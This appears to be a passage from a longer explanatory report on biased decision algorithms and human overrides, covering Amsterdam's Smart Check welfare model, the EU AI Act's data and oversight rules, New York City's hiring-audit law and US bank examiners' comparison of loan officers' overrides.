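Amsterdam set out in 2021 to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. The model, called Smart Check, predicted which benefit applications needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government list of algorithms in public use, the city trained the model on historical data, and it used 15 facts about each application. An employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the applications it flagged.

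For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained several versions of the model and data from its use. The city had taken unusual care. It consulted academics, chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, and asked a council of welfare recipients for their views. The council sharply criticised the project.

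Early tests nevertheless found ethnic bias. According to Mark in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men, although none of its 15 criteria was a sensitive trait. This can happen when other facts in an application, such as how often someone has moved house, differ between groups.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others while the model learns. (Reweighting a test, by contrast, changes only the score.) In a common version of the method, each case gets the weight

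*w*(*g*, *y*) = *P*(*g*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*g*, *y*),

where *g* is the applicant's group, *y* is the label and *P* is a share of the training data. Suppose the data contain 200 migrants, of whom officials marked 100 as needing investigation, and 800 other people, of whom they marked 200. The rates are 50% and 25%, and the overall rate is 30%. Each marked migrant gets a weight of 0.6 and each unmarked migrant 1.4. For the others, the weights are 1.2 and about 0.93. The weighted rate is now 30% in both groups, so the model has less reason to treat facts that are typical of migrants as signs of fraud.

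The revised model looked fairer, and the city tried it on real applications. Bias appeared again, but against different groups. In describing the investigation, the Rainforest Journalism Fund mentions bias against women, and Mark also mentions bias against Dutch nationals.

Reweighting could have contributed to the change, because it balances only the groups the developers choose, and only in the old data. To lower migrants' scores, the model has to treat some of its 15 facts differently, which also changes the scores of everyone else who shares those facts. New applicants may also have differed from past ones, or the pilot may have included too few people in some groups for a reliable result. The published accounts show that the bias changed, but not which of these caused it.

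Human review in Amsterdam could not fully undo the harm when the model wrongly flagged a woman, because an employee could clear her only after an investigation she should not have faced. A British operator, by contrast, can reject a false face match before the police have any contact with the person.

The pilot also let the city compare the model with its own staff, which the laboratory's test of police software did not do. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was no more effective than human caseworkers. The city scrapped the model because it was unfair and brought no gain in accuracy. The caseworkers may still have been biased, since the decision shows only that the city had too little reason to change its process.

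One city's failure doesn't show how often attempts to remove bias from a model fail. Amsterdam is also unusual because many agencies never look for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's problems are well documented largely because the city tested for them and released the results.

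## What laws and supervisors require of test data and overrides

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias. European Union law will soon require the makers of many such systems to do the same, and New York City already requires employers to publish results by race and sex for some hiring software. Both laws deal mainly with the software and contain little about the people who can overrule it. US bank examiners have long compared loan officers' overrides across groups.

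### Representative data under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit model.

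The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether data meet this standard depends on the system's intended purpose, including the people and places it is meant for. Several datasets can meet the standard together, so a provider could combine a random sample of users with a second set of extra people from small groups. Providers must also look for likely biases, act to reduce them and identify gaps in their data.

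The Act doesn't define "sufficiently", so it is unclear whether a medical test set that matches the population but has only 15 pregnant patients would pass. A provider would struggle to defend such a set, though, because the Act requires documentation of "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", as Laux and Ruschemeier point out.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

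The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the rules. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, nobody can say whether these requirements improve test data or human review.

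### Human oversight and automation bias

Providers will also have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any situation. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

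A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose false matches can do some of the worst damage.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They doubt that the provider is the right party to bear the duty. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how readily people defer to a machine. A provider might simply put a warning in the manual. They argue the law should require measures that actually reduce overreliance.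 They also argue that deployers plausibly share the duty, because deployers must appoint overseers with the necessary competence and training.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that if the law addresses only excessive trust in AI systems, providers have a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject their output. When reviewers then reject good advice, the deployer and the people affected are worse off. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep people in charge. That choice looks worse if prejudice makes the errors fall mainly on one group.

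Enforcement will be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI system. An expert could instead examine the conditions in which the reviewer worked, using evidence such as time stamps showing that the reviewer approved each case within seconds.

Even the right answer may be in dispute. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most selected group. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The reviewer can see that this breaks the promise but may still reasonably think the selection is fair, because one more woman would have made the rates equal and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios.

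### Does the Act require anyone to check overrides for discrimination?

The Act's provisions on data, oversight and deployers do not expressly require an organisation to compare its overrides by group. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, use representative input data where they control it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs need not show who made the final decision. *Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification.

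*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not show how people exercised oversight. A bank could keep such logs faithfully and still not know how often its officers refused migrants whom the model had rated low risk.

An explanatory passage in the European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, acknowledges that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers". The amendment therefore lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when other data won't work, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This should make it easier for a bank to compare overrides by ethnicity, if "bias detection" covers its staff's decisions as well as the model's. But the provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article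 4a*, "does not create any obligation" for deployers to check for bias.

A regulator might still derive a duty from the AI Act's general requirement that oversight aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. A prejudiced refusal can also break ordinary discrimination law, regardless of the AI Act. But to prove a pattern of discrimination, a rejected applicant needs figures on how the bank treated other people, and the bank may never have compiled them.

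### New York City's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the required calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Auditors must calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, and do the same for combinations such as Black women. This avoids the fault that Gender Shades exposed in scores for one trait at a time.

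The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its auditing duty, although it may be breaking other laws.

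Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. Auditors then compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, but an employer may use the scores very differently. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them are men.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, and a tool that picked the best applicants could score well below 1 if those in one group happened to be better qualified.

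The audit must generally use historical data, which come from employers' real use of the tool. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* describes exceptions for employers that have never used the tool or have too little data. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines "test data" as any audit data that aren't historical. Gerchick and colleagues found problems with how auditors used test data, and with audits that pooled data without explaining how. A pooled result may describe a mix of applicants quite unlike those of the employer that publishes it.

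An audit may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The law also doesn't require results for age, disability or pregnancy.

A bigger problem is that some people don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 40 people applied in Gerchick and colleagues' example without giving their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 40 of 140 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.57. If all 40 were men, it selected 50 of 140 men, and women have the higher selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in the real audits.

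### The recruiter after the audit

The audit covers nothing after the tool's output. In the same example, suppose one of two recruiters chooses whom to interview from the people the tool advanced.

| Stage | Men, of 100 | Women, of 100 | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advances | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Recruiter A interviews | 30 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Recruiter B interviews | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |

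The employer publishes 0.8 whichever recruiter it has. Recruiter A might have good reasons for the choices, but the audit wouldn't prompt anyone to ask about those reasons.

A hiring tool can fall outside the law when humans keep discretion over the decisions. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the final version of the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs qualify. The law does not require employers to audit their recruiters, and an employer who says that its recruiters make the real decisions may not have to audit the tool either.

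Few audits have appeared. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, found only 13 audit reports. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, 96% were above 0.8, but 20% had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, nearly all of which use software to track applicants. The number of employers breaking the law is unknown, because outsiders can't tell which tools it covers. The published ratios may also make the industry look better than it is if companies with bad results were less willing to publish.

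The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. All this evidence concerns whether employers did the paperwork, not whether the law made hiring fairer.

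### How US bank examiners compare overrides

Fair lending supervision has the clearest established method for auditing overrides. Many lenders set a minimum credit score but let loan officers depart from it. A low-side override approves an applicant below the minimum, and a high-side override refuses one above it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and several other traits, so examiners check whether either kind of override favours one group.

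Federal regulators described the approach in their *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009). Warning signs include unclear guidance on when staff may override the score, poor records of their reasons, and a high override rate. An examiner with enough data can then compare the rates by group. Imagine a bank with these figures:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
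| Above the minimum score | 1,000 | 200 |
| Refused anyway | 50 (5%) | 24 (12%) |
| Below the minimum score | 300 | 100 |
| Approved anyway | 30 (10%) | 4 (4%) |

Both gaps put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but as the bail example showed, unequal rates don't prove discrimination. So examiners also read files, looking for cases where the bank approved a white applicant but refused a Black applicant who was at least as well qualified. If an officer excused a white applicant's low score because the applicant had been a customer for 20 years, examiners check whether the bank did the same for a Black customer of 20 years. The bank gets a chance to explain any difference. For example, the refused applicants might have had debts that the score left out.

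Reading files deals with the problem of private information better than a statistical comparison alone, at least where officers wrote the information down. It can't show how a refused applicant would have repaid. It also requires records of race, which US mortgage lenders must generally collect but most other consumer lenders are not allowed to, so examiners have sometimes had to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

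Override records can reveal problems with a model as well as with a loan officer's decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) advised banks that a model may need rebuilding if overriding it consistently produces better results.

In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that harm one group more than another without adequate justification. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining for it that July. A minimum score that excludes far more Black loan applicants now gets less federal attention. The order did not target disparate treatment, which means treating similar people differently because of a trait such as race. Comparing overrides mainly tests for disparate treatment, such as a loan officer waiving the minimum score only for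 white applicants, which is still illegal.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. The promise of a human check then makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the agency can blame an official who had little chance of catching the mistake.

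A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly worries that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human checks work. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

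Green's proposal requires evidence before an agency relies on human overrides, but it doesn't require banning them. A strong argument against a ban is that it would also prevent corrections. Child protection workers narrowed the racial gap that their tool alone would have produced, and about 10% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm.

The harder disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would not let agencies use the algorithm. Someone who thinks the existing human process is bad might prefer to try the algorithm with an imperfect check. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can get the kind of evidence Green wants, but some of its main results were still borderline after 16 months. Most small agencies could not run such a trial, so a strict version of Green's rule would probably stop them from using these tools, including some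 that would have helped.

### Tests of written reasons, hidden traits and second reviews

Regulators often ask for a written reason for an override, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to type in a correction discouraged good overrides as well as bad ones. But that requirement added work without asking for an explanation, so requiring reasons might do better. In Kentucky, a few words were enough to meet the requirement to give a reason, so it didn't demand much thought. Reasons are probably most useful when someone later compares them across applicants, as bank examiners do.

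Hiding the person's race or sex can backfire, though it seems a more direct remedy. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, studied a French programme that randomly gave participating employers either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Employers with the anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The employers had volunteered, and many may already have been well disposed towards those candidates. Without names, they couldn't make allowances for a weak point on a minority candidate's résumé. Hiding names might work better with prejudiced employers, but they are less likely to volunteer. The experiment didn't involve AI advice, but hiding race would also prevent the caseworkers who said they considered it to allow for biased reporting from doing so.

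The benefit of a second review depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false face matches and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. But suppose one false match in five is such a close lookalike that everybody accepts it, and each reviewer independently accepts one in eight of the others. Each still accepts 30% overall, but about 21% now get past both. Shared prejudices would weaken the check in the same way. Requiring two people to agree also rejects more true matches.

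Logging override rates by group seems largely untested as a way to change behaviour. If managers told staff to equalise the rates, a loan officer could comply by refusing a few more white applicants at random, which would help no one. A log of overrides also misses the wrong outputs that a prejudiced reviewer accepts. Supervisors could find these by having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the advice, then checking whose cases the advice changed and in which direction. This takes more time per case, and reviewers who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice.
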